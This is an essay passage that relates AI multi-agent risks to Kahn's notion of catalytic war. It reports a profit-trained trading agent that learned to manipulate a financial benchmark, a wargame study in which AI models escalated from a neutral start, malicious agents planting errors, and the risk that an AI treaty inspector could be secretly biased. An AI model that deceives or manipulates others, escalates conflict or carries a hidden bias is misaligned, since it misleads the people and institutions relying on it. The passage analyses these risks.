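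Agents can also learn to mislead. Hammond and colleagues describe a trading agent, trained only to maximize profit, that learned to manipulate a financial benchmark and so gave other traders a false picture of the market. This suggests a strange version of catalytic war, in which an agent that profited from other agents' quarrels might learn to provoke them without being told to. Kahn's provocateur, by contrast, was an ambitious or desperate government with a plan. Hammond and colleagues also warn that malicious agents could plant errors and let them spread through a network, which is closer to what Kahn had in mind.

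The evidence on escalation is mixed. In a 2024 study that Hammond and colleagues discuss, AI agents played the leaders of eight countries. All five models tested showed some escalation, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available. Those models are long out of date, and a game without real casualties is a poor guide to how a government would use an AI adviser. A real case occurred in the stock market on 6 May 2010, when American shares lost about a trillion dollars in value in fifteen minutes. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading programs helped make the crash worse but did not cause it.

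The 2010 crash also shows that a temporary halt in trading can end such a spiral. Hammond and colleagues suggest forced pauses for other groups of AI agents in safety-critical settings. A pause works on a stock exchange because somebody has the authority to impose it on everyone. Nobody has that authority over two hostile states, so both governments would have to agree in advance on a pause for their military systems.

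Promises can help end a conflict or make it impossible to stop. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to guarantee that its missiles would launch even if an attack disabled its leaders. Such a threat is believable because it is hard to call off. But if the system had wrongly detected an attack, there would have been little chance to correct the error. AI could make far more complicated threats believable in the same way, which gives governments a reason to take decisions away from people who might reconsider them.

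But AI might also make some peaceful promises easier to believe. An AI inspector could examine a country's secret weapons, report only whether they complied with a treaty, and then erase everything else it had learned, which a human inspector can't do. It could also help with a problem Fearon describes, that private information keeps some states from reaching a settlement. Before letting the inspector in, though, each government would want to be sure that nobody had secretly made it favor the other side.
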